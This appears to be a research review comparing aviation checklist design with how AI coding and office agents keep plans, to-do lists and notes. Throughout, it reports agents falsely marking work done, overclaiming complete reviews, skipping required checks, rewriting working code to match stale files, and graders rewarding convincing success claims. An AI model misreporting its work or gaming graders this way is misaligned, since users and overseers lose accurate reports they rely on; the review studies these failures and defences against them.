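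Chance also affects these comparisons. When Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times, the results differed significantly between runs. They therefore repeated the analysis using only the problems that a model had either always or never fixed, which left 287 to 401 per model. The main patterns remained, but DeepSeek-V3 no longer showed a small gain from patching first. On 31 problems from the harder SWE-Bench Pro, compliance was 13 percent lower on average.

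### Business procedures, whole or one step at a time

SOP-Bench, a benchmark with more than 2,000 tasks, pairs simulated tools with expert-written procedures for company work such as classifying dangerous goods or checking that a business customer is genuine. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) used it to compare two ways of giving an agent the same procedure. In one, the whole procedure was in the prompt. In the other, a server enforced the procedure as a read-do list, releasing each step only after the agent reported finishing the one before.

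The experiment included 15,475 trials with 13 procedures and four models. A trial counted as adherent if the agent called at least half of the tools that the procedure required. Each cell shows the result when the agent received the whole procedure at once, then the result when it received one step at a time. The figures leave out one procedure that had too many branches to score.

| Model | Adherent runs | Runs both correct and adherent | Change in all correct runs |
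|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% to 95% | 61.0% to 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% to 97% | 78.6% to 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% to 99% | 84.8% to 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% to 99% | 85.5% to 83.8% | −3.8 points |

Giving agents one step at a time mostly stopped them from abandoning the procedure, but they may still have skipped individual steps. If a run counts as adherent only when it includes every expected tool, the adherence rate falls from 87 to 84 percent for GLM 5 and from 89 to 83 percent for Kimi K2.5. These stricter figures are uncertain because the benchmark does not specify which tools each case needs.

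The procedure for checking business customers shows why a correct answer is poor evidence that an agent followed the steps. With the whole procedure in the prompt, Kimi K2.5 judged 71 of 90 cases correctly, but in 34 of those it called fewer than half of the required tools. When given one step at a time, it judged 54 correctly and called at least half of the required tools in all of them. The same change reduced DeepSeek V3.2's correct cases from 73 to 35. Correct cases in which it called at least half of the tools only fell from 37 to 35, so nearly all of the lost answers were ones it had reached while calling fewer than half.

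Agents shown only one step at a time did worse on some procedures with many branches, where they could not look ahead. The average score across the four models fell by 21.6 points for classifying videos and by 14.0 for one version of detecting referral fraud. The method also cost two to three times as much.

How clearly the procedures were written mattered more than how they were delivered to the agent. Schabert and Peters rewrote them to name the tool for each step, state the thresholds for decisions, cover unusual cases and mark what the agent must do. DeepSeek V3.2's success rate rose from 61 to 83 percent. But the share of its correct answers that it reached with too few tool calls also rose, from 0.3 to 5.1 percent, apparently because the clearer text let the model infer answers without using the tools.

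### House rules in software projects

Many software projects include a file of instructions for agents, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared these files with agents' commits in real projects. They used a language model to write a small program to check each instruction, and could test 2,053 instructions. Agents followed 54.4 percent of these in every relevant commit and 37.3 percent in none.

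These figures are rough. When the researchers inspected 94 of the checking programs, only 67 tested the instruction correctly. A faulty program can make it look as if agents always or never follow an instruction, which may explain part of the split. Half of the instructions also had three or fewer relevant commits. The study provides little evidence about skipped steps, because following an instruction such as "run the linter" (a linter checks code for common faults) leaves no trace in the finished files. Most of the instructions that Voria and colleagues could test concerned the code itself.

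Agents also follow a rule less reliably as a session goes on. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested a trivial rule in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The agent had to begin each new or changed function with a fixed comment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied for about 83 percent of functions in tasks that needed one or two functions, and for 45 to 73 percent in tasks that needed 15 or more. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6 percent on average. At that rate, an agent that starts at 70 percent compliance would fall to about 57 percent ten functions later.

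The length of the file and the position of the rule in it made no detectable difference. McMillan noticed the decline only while analyzing the data, and one of the three long tasks showed no steady decline, so the finding needs to be replicated. It fits with the benefit of repeating a plan every few steps.

### Required checks, and rules that agents never open

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, studied rules that open-source projects set for contributions made with AI. Some projects require contributors to run certain checks before submitting, which makes skipping them a clear omission. The table shows how often agents ran at least one of the required checks:

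| Condition | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project left as it was | 92% | 54% | 42% | 4% |
| Rule quoted in AGENTS.md | 92% | 46% | 42% | 8% |
| After one message naming the broken rule | 100% | 97% | 90% | 100% |

Quoting the rule to agents at the start hardly changed what they did, but telling them afterward what they had left out corrected nearly all the omissions. The agents were able to run the checks, then, but in everyday use a person or program would first have to notice the missing check. The true omission rates may be higher than those measured, because an agent passed if it ran just one of several required checks.

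The agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, not counting cases where the harness loaded the rule automatically. None of them declined to contribute to projects that ban AI contributions. When a message told them about the ban and asked them to withdraw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7 of 30 cases and GPT-5.5 in none.

Automatic checks outside the model can also help. A tool called ContextCov turns the rules in an AGENTS.md file into such checks. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports 88.3 percent compliance with ContextCov, compared with 67.0 percent when the same rules were only in the prompt.

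### Following the rules without solving more tasks

Agents that follow instructions more closely don't necessarily succeed more often. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written instruction files. Agents used the tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests when they had a file. But the developers' files raised the success rate by only 2.4 percentage points, which could be chance, and increased costs by up to 19 percent. Files written by a model slightly lowered the success rate, which could also be chance.

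The benchmark tests only whether the code works, so it misses much of what the files are for, such as getting agents to follow the project's conventions. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on success with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it had at most 17 tasks per model and would have detected even a 30-point difference only 57 percent of the time. In one project, the file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, which is a reasonable way to save time as long as it still ran the tests that mattered.

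### Instructions for a whole kind of work

A skill file describes how to do one kind of work, such as preparing an invoice, and an agent loads it when needed. Cao and Liu (2026), in *PSE*, tested similar instructions with newer models. They gave agents 600 simulated office tasks in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote general workflow instructions for each field, and the agents received these along with a list of the relevant tools.

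With this help, Opus 5.5's success rate rose from 33 to 55 percent, Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 26 to 53 percent and Claude Haiku 5.5's from 14 to 38 percent. (The paper's text gives lower starting points, 29 percent for Opus and 5 percent for Haiku.) Even a strong model gained a lot from instructions for unfamiliar work, but part of the gain must come from the tool list, because the other agents had to search for tools. Cao and Liu also built the list from the tools the test tasks needed, an advantage a company writing a skill file for future work would not have.

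A task hierarchy breaks a job into smaller tasks, and those into single actions. *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (Hsiao, Roberts and Smith, 2025) describes one for booking a trip, which splits "choose a departing flight" into "understand the flights tool" and "write the flight to notes". The paper's software gives the model one task at a time, and a second call to a model checks the result before the next task begins.

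One paper argues that splitting a job into a hierarchy of parts helps when the chances of completing each part, multiplied together, exceed the chance of completing the whole job at once. On the paper's four test problems, models with 20 or 70 billion parameters and hand-written hierarchies sometimes beat a model with 120 billion parameters and no hierarchy. Hierarchies written by a model helped less. Since the software checks each part separately, some of the benefit may come from more frequent checking.

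### Sound judgment or omission?

Agents, like pilots, sometimes have good reason to depart from a procedure. To tell a deliberate departure from an oversight, a researcher can first check whether the agent had seen the rule. In the projects that Yang and colleagues left unchanged, agents broke a rule in 248 runs. In 242 of those runs, they had never opened the policy file, so those departures cannot have been decisions about the rule.

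Checking whether the skipping varies with the task also helps distinguish judgment from habit. GPT-5 mini mostly skipped reproduction when a bug was easy and the report already showed where to look, as a sensible programmer might. The DeepSeek models often went straight from reading the code to editing it when they had no plan, which looks more like a habit from training. The pilots in the Bedford crash had likewise skipped their control check before almost every flight, whatever the conditions.

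The most direct test of a step is to run the same task many times with and without it. After allowing for chance, Liu and colleagues found 4 to 16 bugs per model that the model fixed only without a plan. With the plan, the model typically wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug and then kept changing its patch to pass that test, so skipping reproduction worked better in these cases. But the model may have seen the correct fixes during training and succeeded from memory rather than good judgment. Repeating the experiment on bugs newer than the model would remove that doubt.

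An agent that skips a step without a sound reason has not shown good judgment, even if its score rises. Schabert and Peters excluded SOP-Bench's procedure for inspecting warehouse packages because its barcode tool contradicted the benchmark's own answers in 62 of 150 cases. DeepSeek V3.2 got 45 percent right when it followed the procedure one step at a time. With the whole procedure in the prompt, it got 57 percent right by taking the barcode result from the input data instead of relying on the tool. The model took this shortcut without identifying the fault, whereas an agent using judgment would have reported that the tool and the data disagreed.

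Some steps are required even when skipping them wouldn't change the answer. A bank checks a business customer's documents because a fraudulent business can look genuine. An agent that approves the customer without these checks has skipped required steps, even if the customer turns out to be honest.

Agents can also follow a procedure too closely. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90 percent of their choices. Liu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to train agents for maximum compliance. They suggest monitoring compliance during a run and, when a departure looks harmful, reminding the agent of the plan or revising it.

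## When do an agent's list and notes misstate what was done?

Developers usually read an agent's closing report instead of watching every step of its work, and a later session reads the agent's list and notes. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 work reports from real coding sessions and compared them with records of what the agents had done. In 162 of them (37 percent), they found at least one claim that was false or unsupported by the records.

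Such errors can get into an agent's files. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent added four to-do files to a folder that held six, then reported that pending to-dos had gone from 6 to 14. The wrong total stayed in a file called STATE.md until the user asked how the number had jumped.

A written record can go wrong in several ways, shown here with the password-reset page:

| What goes wrong | Example |
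|---|---|
| An item never gets onto the list | The list has no item for running the tests |
| The agent marks an item done without doing it | "Run all tests" shows as completed, but the agent ran none |
| The agent does the work but does not check it | The agent writes code to limit attempts and never tries a sixth attempt |
| A true note goes out of date | The notes name a test folder that someone has since moved |
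| The agent never opens the note | The notes warn of secret links in the log, but the next session does not read them |

### Items that never reach the list

An agent can tick every item truthfully and still leave work undone if the list is incomplete. In a case from Yang and colleagues, a user wanted a web page to offer a dropdown menu of domains. The agent changed one form and reported that all the changes were in place, but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes.

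How often agents fail to write something down is harder to establish. The closest measurement comes from *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (Cai, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents in a simulation of a student's time at college. The agent starts each task with no memory of earlier ones. To attend a weekly class, it must have saved the time with a tool such as a calendar, and must later think to look there. On tasks that the agent had to start without a prompt, GPT-5 had the highest success rate of the models, at 4.7 percent, compared with 88 percent for human students.

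These figures include both failures to write a reminder and failures to read it. Cai and colleagues report that agents often missed a task scheduled for 8:00, even when told the time, because they did not check the schedule. The students could also rely on their own memories, and the models are now more than a year old. Qwen3-235B succeeded on 1.8 percent of these tasks. None of four added memory systems raised that figure, but a prompt encouraging initiative raised it to 3.1 percent.

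### Items marked done without the work

No one seems to have published a count of false completion marks in a to-do tool. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) provides the nearest equivalent, using a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. At the end of a task, the agent writes "success" or "fail" in a database, and a program then checks the apps. The agent had written "success" in 1,425 (76 percent) of the 1,879 failed runs in which it recorded a status. This is not a general rate, because the models were from GPT-4o's generation and Advani left out two agent designs that always wrote "success" when they finished.

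Advani also examined newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in simulated customer service. In one case, an agent told an airline customer that a $686 refund had gone to their card, but the database had no record of it. Agents made false claims like this in just under half of the failed airline and retail tasks, or about a tenth of all runs. The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for a Qwen model. In telephone and internet support, where the simulated customer could check the result, the share was 3 percent. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can see the outcome, but this was a single kind of task and may differ from the others in other ways.

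Recent models also make false claims when a job is long and tedious. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service. All the files fit in each model's context window. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line found only in that file. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs. The agent claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152.

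Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32 percent for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed more, 77 percent, but their users knew the review was incomplete. The researchers made the jobs demanding on purpose and designed them mainly through trial runs with Claude Opus, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work.

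The models' developers also track this problem. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards (reports on a model's abilities and risks) for its Claude 5 models, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among unwanted behaviors in its card for GPT-5.6. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents, agents it has given part of a job, without checking them. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to use subagents, the agents opened every file more often, but they claimed a complete review in half of the runs that were still incomplete.

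Tang, Chen and colleagues identified 16,118 episodes in everyday use in which a developer objected to or corrected an agent's behavior (*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 2026). In 23 percent of them, the agent had misreported its own work. Some agents also marked tasks done without the developer's approval, despite being asked to wait for it. The researchers could not count false reports that nobody challenged. Other evidence is anecdotal. In a Reddit post paraphrased in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), an agent reported updating 15 files, but the user later found that it had missed one.

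### Work done but not checked

An agent can do real work and then claim more than it has checked. Yang and colleagues also analyzed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 56, the agent had treated an edit or a limited check as proof that something worked. One agent rebuilt a plugin that hung on startup, tested it against a stand-in for the real services, and said it should now start normally, but it hung again when the user tried it. In another case, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong repository, and reported "Done".

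Sometimes a check reports success without testing anything. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied a project whose instruction file gave a test command for a folder that had since moved. The command found no tests, but agents often passed its output to a second command that displays only the last few lines, and the system reported success because the second command worked. In 19 of 40 runs with the outdated instruction, Claude Sonnet 5.5's first check ran no tests. Agents generally recovered and fixed the bug, so the harm here was wasted effort. An agent that looked only at the reported status could easily have marked the tests as passed.

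A false message from outside can have the same effect. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on a shopping site and received a success message that the researchers had forged. It declared the task finished without checking the order's status. Four of the six text-based agents declared at least 99 percent of the altered tasks complete, but 54 to 85 percent of those runs had failed.

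When agents misreport their own work, they usually seem to overstate their success. *AgentSWE* (2026) had agents build or improve other agents, then compared their final reports with the record. Nine reports contradicted the record, all of them claiming completion, while none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion did. In four cases, an agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. Users can therefore trust an agent's report that work is unfinished more than its report that work is complete.

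### Agents as judges of their own work

Asking an agent to review its own work is a weak safeguard. Anthropic found that agents tended to praise their work confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where no test can determine whether the work is good.

A separate evaluator agent was also lenient at first. It found real faults, then reasoned that they didn't matter much and approved the work. It also tended to test only the obvious features, so it missed subtler faults. These are one developer's observations, and Anthropic gives no counts.

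Advani tested whether five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could tell false successes from real ones in the customer-service runs. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when given the full task requirements. The three judges that Advani analyzed more closely rated a run as more complete when the agent ended it with confident language, whether or not the agent had succeeded.

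Newer models with access to better evidence are better at detecting false claims. When Yang and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra search the record of the work and asked it to look for false or unsupported claims, it found 60 percent of those that people had identified.

### Notes that were true when written

An accurate note can become harmful when the facts it records change. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up a friend's phone number, finds the matching payment account and saves it. The number later passes to someone else. The next time the user asks the agent to pay the friend, it relies on its note and pays a stranger.

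Ren and Zhang tested this with 700 tasks in simulated apps. Agents attempted each task six times, and after the third attempt the researchers changed the underlying data without telling the agents. Agents that relied on saved notes succeeded 83 percent of the time before the change and 18 percent after it. They also acted on the wrong target 143 times, for example by paying the wrong person. Agents without notes did so once and succeeded 69 percent of the time after the change. Agents with notes showed no such drop in a control group where the data stayed the same.

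Every change in this test altered the correct answer, so the results show how much harm an outdated note can do but don't measure how often notes go out of date. If the success rate without notes is always 69 percent, these figures imply that notes raise the overall success rate as long as fewer than about 22 percent of them are outdated. That calculation treats paying a stranger as no worse than failing to pay anyone, which few users would accept.

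The evidence is better on how often instruction files go out of date, though people, rather than agents, write many of these files. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a check of 356 public repositories that flagged 23 percent of them for having instruction files that refer to missing code.

In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code reported the conflict between the outdated file and the current code in 79 of 80 runs, yet in those runs it still followed the file in 86 percent of its choices. Codex rarely mentioned the conflict. In 20 of its 80 runs it rewrote working code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

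Xu and Wu attribute this to how the text reaches the model. The harness presents the file as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that malicious text on a web page can't take control of an agent. If they are right, a progress file that an agent opens with a tool should carry less weight than an instruction file, but Xu and Wu did not test this.

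Agents can also miss the wider consequences of a change. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which new information made an old memory invalid. The models often accepted an outdated assumption when the user's question contained it. They also struggled to recognize that one change in a user's life made related memories out of date.

### Notes that agents never open

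Fan and colleagues gave agents a tool for retrieving old results, but the agents rarely used it, and it did not help them solve more tasks. In 32 matched comparisons, agents with the tool did better in 15, worse in 14 and equally well in 3, and on average they solved 0.36 percentage points fewer tasks. The smallest model, which had the smallest context window, used the tool most. On one benchmark, it retrieved results 4.3 times per task and solved 3.4 percentage points fewer tasks than it did without the tool.

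An agent can often rerun a command instead of looking up its old result, but rerunning commands won't recover a decision or a warning that exists only in the notes. Evidence that agents ignore notes of this kind is thinner. In the college benchmark, agents did not consult their schedules, and agents working on open-source projects almost never opened the rules for AI contributions. *StateHarness* (2026) describes software meant to detect long periods in which an agent does not consult its working brief, which its developers evidently considered likely enough to guard against.

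### Why agents claim too much

An agent that marks an unfinished step as done is much like a pilot who answers "closed" without looking at the doors. But pilots develop this habit over years of flights on which the doors were closed. An agent does not get bored, and running it thousands of times does not by itself change the model.

Training may produce a similar habit. During reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the grader can't distinguish finished work from a convincing claim, the model can easily score well by claiming success. Hospitals that audit only the forms create a similar incentive for their staff. Smyth and colleagues suggest a second possibility, that the training tasks were easy enough for models to do all the work they reported. The models would then never have learned that doing the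 work matters more than reporting it, and their reports would diverge from their work only on harder tasks. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation.

A grader can fail to discourage false claims. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two training runs in which an agent tried to deliver audio clips before it had permission, and the system refused. In one run the agent apologized, while in the other it said it had delivered the clips. Both agents later got permission and delivered the clips properly, and both received full reward because the grader checked only the final result.

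According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI has said its o3 model made false claims because graders rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by adding impossible tasks to training and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48 percent of the runs in which the review was incomplete, though the rate might have been higher without the training changes.

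The evidence is mixed on whether harder tasks encourage false claims. Smyth and colleagues point out that claiming a job is done takes the same effort however hard the job is, and cite a finding by the evaluator METR that models cheat most on the hardest tasks. But in Advani's app tasks, agents that failed reported success more often on the easiest tasks (88 percent) than on the hardest (70 percent). They often did so after very few actions, which suggests that they had underestimated the remaining work. Some false reports, such as the count of 14 to-dos, may simply be mistakes.

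### Within a run, between sessions and between models

Agents can become less reliable within a single run. Claude Code, for example, followed a simple commenting rule less often as a session went on. But false claims don't depend on such a decline. In the review jobs, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed to have done a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

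When sessions share a notes file, a false completion mark can mislead every later session until someone corrects it. By contrast, a pilot who answers a checklist item without looking endangers one flight, because the next crew sets up the cockpit again. If each session has a 5 percent chance of adding a false mark and no session checks the old ones, the chance that the file contains at least one after 20 sessions is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent.

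Agents may not correct such files unprompted. In 732 runs with outdated, corrected or deleted instructions, Mehtiyev and colleagues never saw an agent repair the instruction file, even when it noticed that other parts were out of date. For one of the three instructions they studied, the outdated line led Claude Sonnet 5.5 to make about two extra tool calls per run, and these would recur in every later session that needed the line.

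Problems tend to recur from one session to the next. Tang and colleagues found that 52 percent of sessions had a problem when the previous session in the same project had one, compared with 34 percent otherwise. False reporting also recurred more often than expected by chance. Shared notes may contribute, but problems may also recur because some projects are harder and some developers object more readily.

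A new model can change an agent's habits overnight for everyone who uses it, whereas the habits of a group of people usually change gradually. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a strong tendency to wrap up work early, which was largely gone in Opus 4.5. False reporting has been more persistent. Tang and colleagues found that problems per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but that false reports made up a growing share of those problems. This does not mean false reports became more common overall, and the rise in their share was not statistically significant within either code-editor or command-line sessions alone. In Smyth and colleagues' experiment with subagents, stronger models from Anthropic and OpenAI were no more likely than weaker ones to disclose that a review was incomplete.

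## How should a list be designed so that a tick means the step was done?

Pilots and agents can both tick off a step they have not done, because ticking an item does not require doing it. A designer can make a tick more reliable by choosing which items to list, when to check them, what evidence each one requires, and which person or device ticks it off.

### Which items, and how many?

Degani and Wiener quote Boeing's policy for the 757 checklist, which was to include only steps whose omission would directly harm normal operation. Boeing left out anything the airplane's alerting system reported. Some airlines kept those items because alerting systems can fail, as the takeoff warning did in Detroit.

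People tend to take shortcuts with long lists. One airline's DC-9-50 checklist had 81 items from engine start to takeoff, and its pilots worried about poor discipline on short flights, when a crew may run the list up to ten times a day. But pilots can easily memorize a short list and stop reading it. Degani watched six crews fly the 757 with a short checklist, and two flew a whole leg without using it in the air. Both legs were short and came at the end of the day, so tiredness may be as good an explanation as the list's length.

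Dismukes and Berman recommend splitting any item that covers several controls, or requiring an answer for each part. In response to "hydraulics", the pilot would say "gauges checked and switches on" instead of "checked and on". During their study, one airline changed "pressurization: checked" to "bleeds and packs: on and auto", which named the switches but still did not direct pilots to the pressure readings. Dismukes and Berman suggest a separate item for those, which the pilot would answer with the actual reading. They acknowledge that this makes the list longer, which increases the risk of missing an item.

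Length matters less when software does the checking, because a program does not get tired. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an agent that judges another agent's work is instructed to list every requirement separately and find specific evidence for each, instead of giving one verdict on several together. *Veritas* (2026) describes software that generates such checks. Each check may cover only what the available evidence can show, and the agent writing it must not invent criteria for requirements that the evidence can't settle. A person still has to look at those requirements, so the list should show them as unchecked.

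### When should the check happen?

Degani and Wiener advise putting the most critical items near the start of a checklist, before an interruption is likely. In Madrid, the flaps were the last of nine items on the list that the crew left unfinished, so this order might have saved the flap check. They also recommend these measures:

- Finish the taxi checklist as close to the gate as possible, far from active runways.
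- Repeat items such as flaps on a later list if new information could change the setting before takeoff.
- End each list with a spoken call that it is complete, so that both pilots know they can turn to other work.

These guidelines can conflict. For example, listing items in the order of the cockpit layout makes them easier to remember but may put a critical item last. Degani and Wiener would usually put the critical item first.

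The obvious time for an agent to check its work is when it tries to stop, which a harness can detect because the model replies without calling a tool. At that point, the harnesses in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) send the agent a message asking for a final check. Some versions also send the message when 80 percent of the time limit has passed, which leaves time to fix any problems the check finds.

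A single reminder to verify can miss errors introduced after it. One harness in *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches For Agent Harness Optimization* (2026) asks for verification the first time the agent says it has finished, then accepts the next such message even if the agent broke something while acting on the reminder. *Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (2026) describes a stricter rule for an agent that writes mathematics in a form a computer can check. Any edit to the source cancels the earlier result, so the agent has to compile the new version before it can finish. This serves the same purpose as repeating the flap check after a change of runway.

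### Read-do or do-verify?

A do-verify list suits work that people know well, as long as they do the work before they open the list. It suits emergencies less well, because crews rarely practice them and have not memorized most of the steps. According to PRISM's *Cockpit Checklist Fundementals* (2023), the US Federal Aviation Administration tells its inspectors not to approve do-verify lists for emergencies unless the operator has substantial evidence that they work.

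A read-do list for an emergency also has to fit the machine's timing. *Design Guidance for Emergency and Abnormal Checklists in Aviation* (Burian, 2006) gives the example of a system that needs ten seconds to complete one action before the crew may start the next, so the list must include that wait. When the work involves more than one pilot, the list should also state who does each item. More detail leaves a stressed pilot with less to remember, but it takes longer to read.

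With agents too, if a step leaves a visible result, such as a file or a working page, a check at the end can show whether the agent did it. Other steps, such as examining a customer's documents before approving an account, leave no trace in the result, so the harness needs to record the action itself or release the steps one at a time. In Schabert and Peters's trials, more agents followed the procedure when steps were released one at a time, but three of the four models got fewer answers right.

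### What counts as evidence?

A pilot can say "set" without looking, so Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots state the actual value. They quote a pilot who answered "checked and set" when the speed display still showed the landing speed from the previous flight. The crew noticed only during the takeoff roll. The pilot suggested that crews instead answer with what they see, such as "altimeters 30.10".

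Stating a value doesn't prove the step was done either. The Madrid first officer said "eleven" when the flaps were at zero. Degani and Wiener also advise touching each control. Dismukes and Berman recommend that one pilot point to a new setting and the other confirm it aloud. Both methods make it harder to answer from habit, but Dismukes and Berman say experiments still need to test whether their countermeasures work.

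With agents, a designer can require a record that a program can read. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025) does this for research tasks. A task to train a model must specify a run identifier, measurements with permitted ranges, the names of the files it should produce, and a final status of "finished". Reviewing agents reject a specification that lists no files or has a placeholder instead of a run identifier. The ranges still need to be chosen carefully, because the example accepts any error score from 0 to 5, and a score in that range may show only that the training ran, not that the model is any good.

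The evidence should also come from the thing the user asked for. In *StateAct* (2026), a separate checker sees the original task and the computer but not the agent's plan or its explanation of why it has finished. The checker must find the real calendar entry or saved spreadsheet itself, and rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. If something is missing, the agent gets up to three rounds to correct it.

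*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) applies similar rules to computer networks. Each piece of evidence has an exact query, a condition for success and a rule for how recent it must be. The system needs an observation from each device to show that two devices recognize each other as neighbors.

Sometimes there is no adequate evidence that a step was done. The final-check message in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* tells the agent that rereading code is not evidence, and to say "unverified" if it can't run the program. In a to-do tool with only "pending", "in progress" and "completed", no status fits that answer, so a fourth is worth adding.

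### Items that the aircraft closes

The Boeing 777's electronic checklist, certified in 1996, takes some of the ticking away from pilots. Boorman (2001), in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*, explains how it works:

- Sensors detect the positions of many switches and levers. The line for such a control turns green only when the control is in the required position.
- A box marks the current line and jumps back to any line the crew skipped.
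- If the crew turn to something else, the display keeps their place.
- "CHECKLIST COMPLETE" appears only when every line is complete.
- The display always brings up the next normal checklist in sequence. A crew that skipped the taxi list, as in Detroit, would see it when they tried to run the next one, with the flap line still open.

Sensors cannot close every item, so pilots still have to confirm some themselves, such as that they held a briefing. The 2001 version also did not warn a crew before takeoff if they had never opened the checklist. According to *Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists* (Myers, 2016), later Boeing aircraft alert the crew to an unfinished list in critical phases of flight.

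Twenty-seven operators were flying 320 of these airplanes by 2001, and about 7,000 pilots had trained on the checklist. Boorman reports that the checklist consistently prevented errors but gives no counts. Myers cites an unpublished Boeing simulator study that found 46 percent fewer errors with this checklist than with a paper one.

Boorman also used past accidents to estimate the benefit. Two Boeing employees studied 81 accidents that might have involved checklist errors. For each one, they multiplied the probability that such an error had occurred by the probability that an electronic checklist would have prevented the accident. The products added up to 8.3 accidents prevented by a list without sensors or links to the airplane's alerts, 15.2 by the 777's list, and 19.5 by a list that also warned of unfinished checks. Boorman acknowledges that the two employees were not impartial, since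 both had worked with the checklist. The figures are expert guesses, but they suggest that keeping track of open items provides about half the benefit of the 777's system, even without sensors.

Independent experiments support the basic idea. Degani and Wiener describe two by Rouse and colleagues in the early 1980s, in which people made fewer errors with a computer checklist than with a paper one. The second experiment used a flight simulator and a computer that sensed the state of the aircraft, and in that one paper was faster. Even a simple place to check off each item may help. Veillette (2012), in *Give E-Checklists an A+*, cites the nuclear handbook's estimates of 3 errors per 1,000 items with such a place and 10 without. On a 50-item list, checking items off would reduce the chance of at least one omission from 39.5 to about 14 percent.

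### When sensing weakens the pilots' own check

When a checklist marks an item complete automatically, the pilot has less reason to look at the control. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, compared three designs with 12 airline crews in a NASA simulator: a paper list, a list that sensed the aircraft's state but required a pilot to acknowledge every item, and a list that marked completed items automatically. They reported evidence that a list that fully duplicates the pilots' own monitoring may have a drawback.

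Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, examined how the crews handled damage to both engines. They concluded that crews who rely on the checklist for a system's state, instead of looking at the system itself, gather less information and may make dangerous errors. One of the four crews with paper lists and five of the eight with electronic lists shut down the less damaged engine. With so few crews, that difference could easily be chance. An observer in the cockpit also gave the crews with the automatic list the highest overall ratings.

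Dismukes and Berman worry that pilots will do the setup from memory, without the checklist, if they expect the display to show any steps they missed. Pilots also need to stay in practice with paper checklists for days when the electronic one is out of service.

### Items that the agent cannot close

A harness can prevent an agent from finishing while items are open. *Mingbird* (2026), a harness for small models, rejects a run in which the agent has done no work, checks the plan for unfinished steps, and compares the agent's summary with the files. It runs the task's tests only if the working folder contains a test file.

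Such a gate adds little if it reads only the agent's own list, because the agent can pass it by marking every item completed. *Bounded Loops* (2026) therefore counts a step as done only when a separate check has recorded a pass, regardless of what the agent claims.

The agent should not be able to change the requirements either, as it can when it rewrites its own to-do list. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026), the harness holds a fixed list of which answers are required, and the agent does not write that list. The agent cites tool results for each answer, and a program checks whether they support it. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) makes a related point: omissions can be detected only by comparison with a set of items that someone committed to beforehand.

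Telling an agent not to edit something protects it less than making the edit impossible. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* describes a checker that is instructed only to read, although the harness does not prevent it from writing. The harness also requires the checker to give findings and a reason before ending a task, but does not test whether they are correct, so a confident but wrong verdict can end a task that the agent could have completed.

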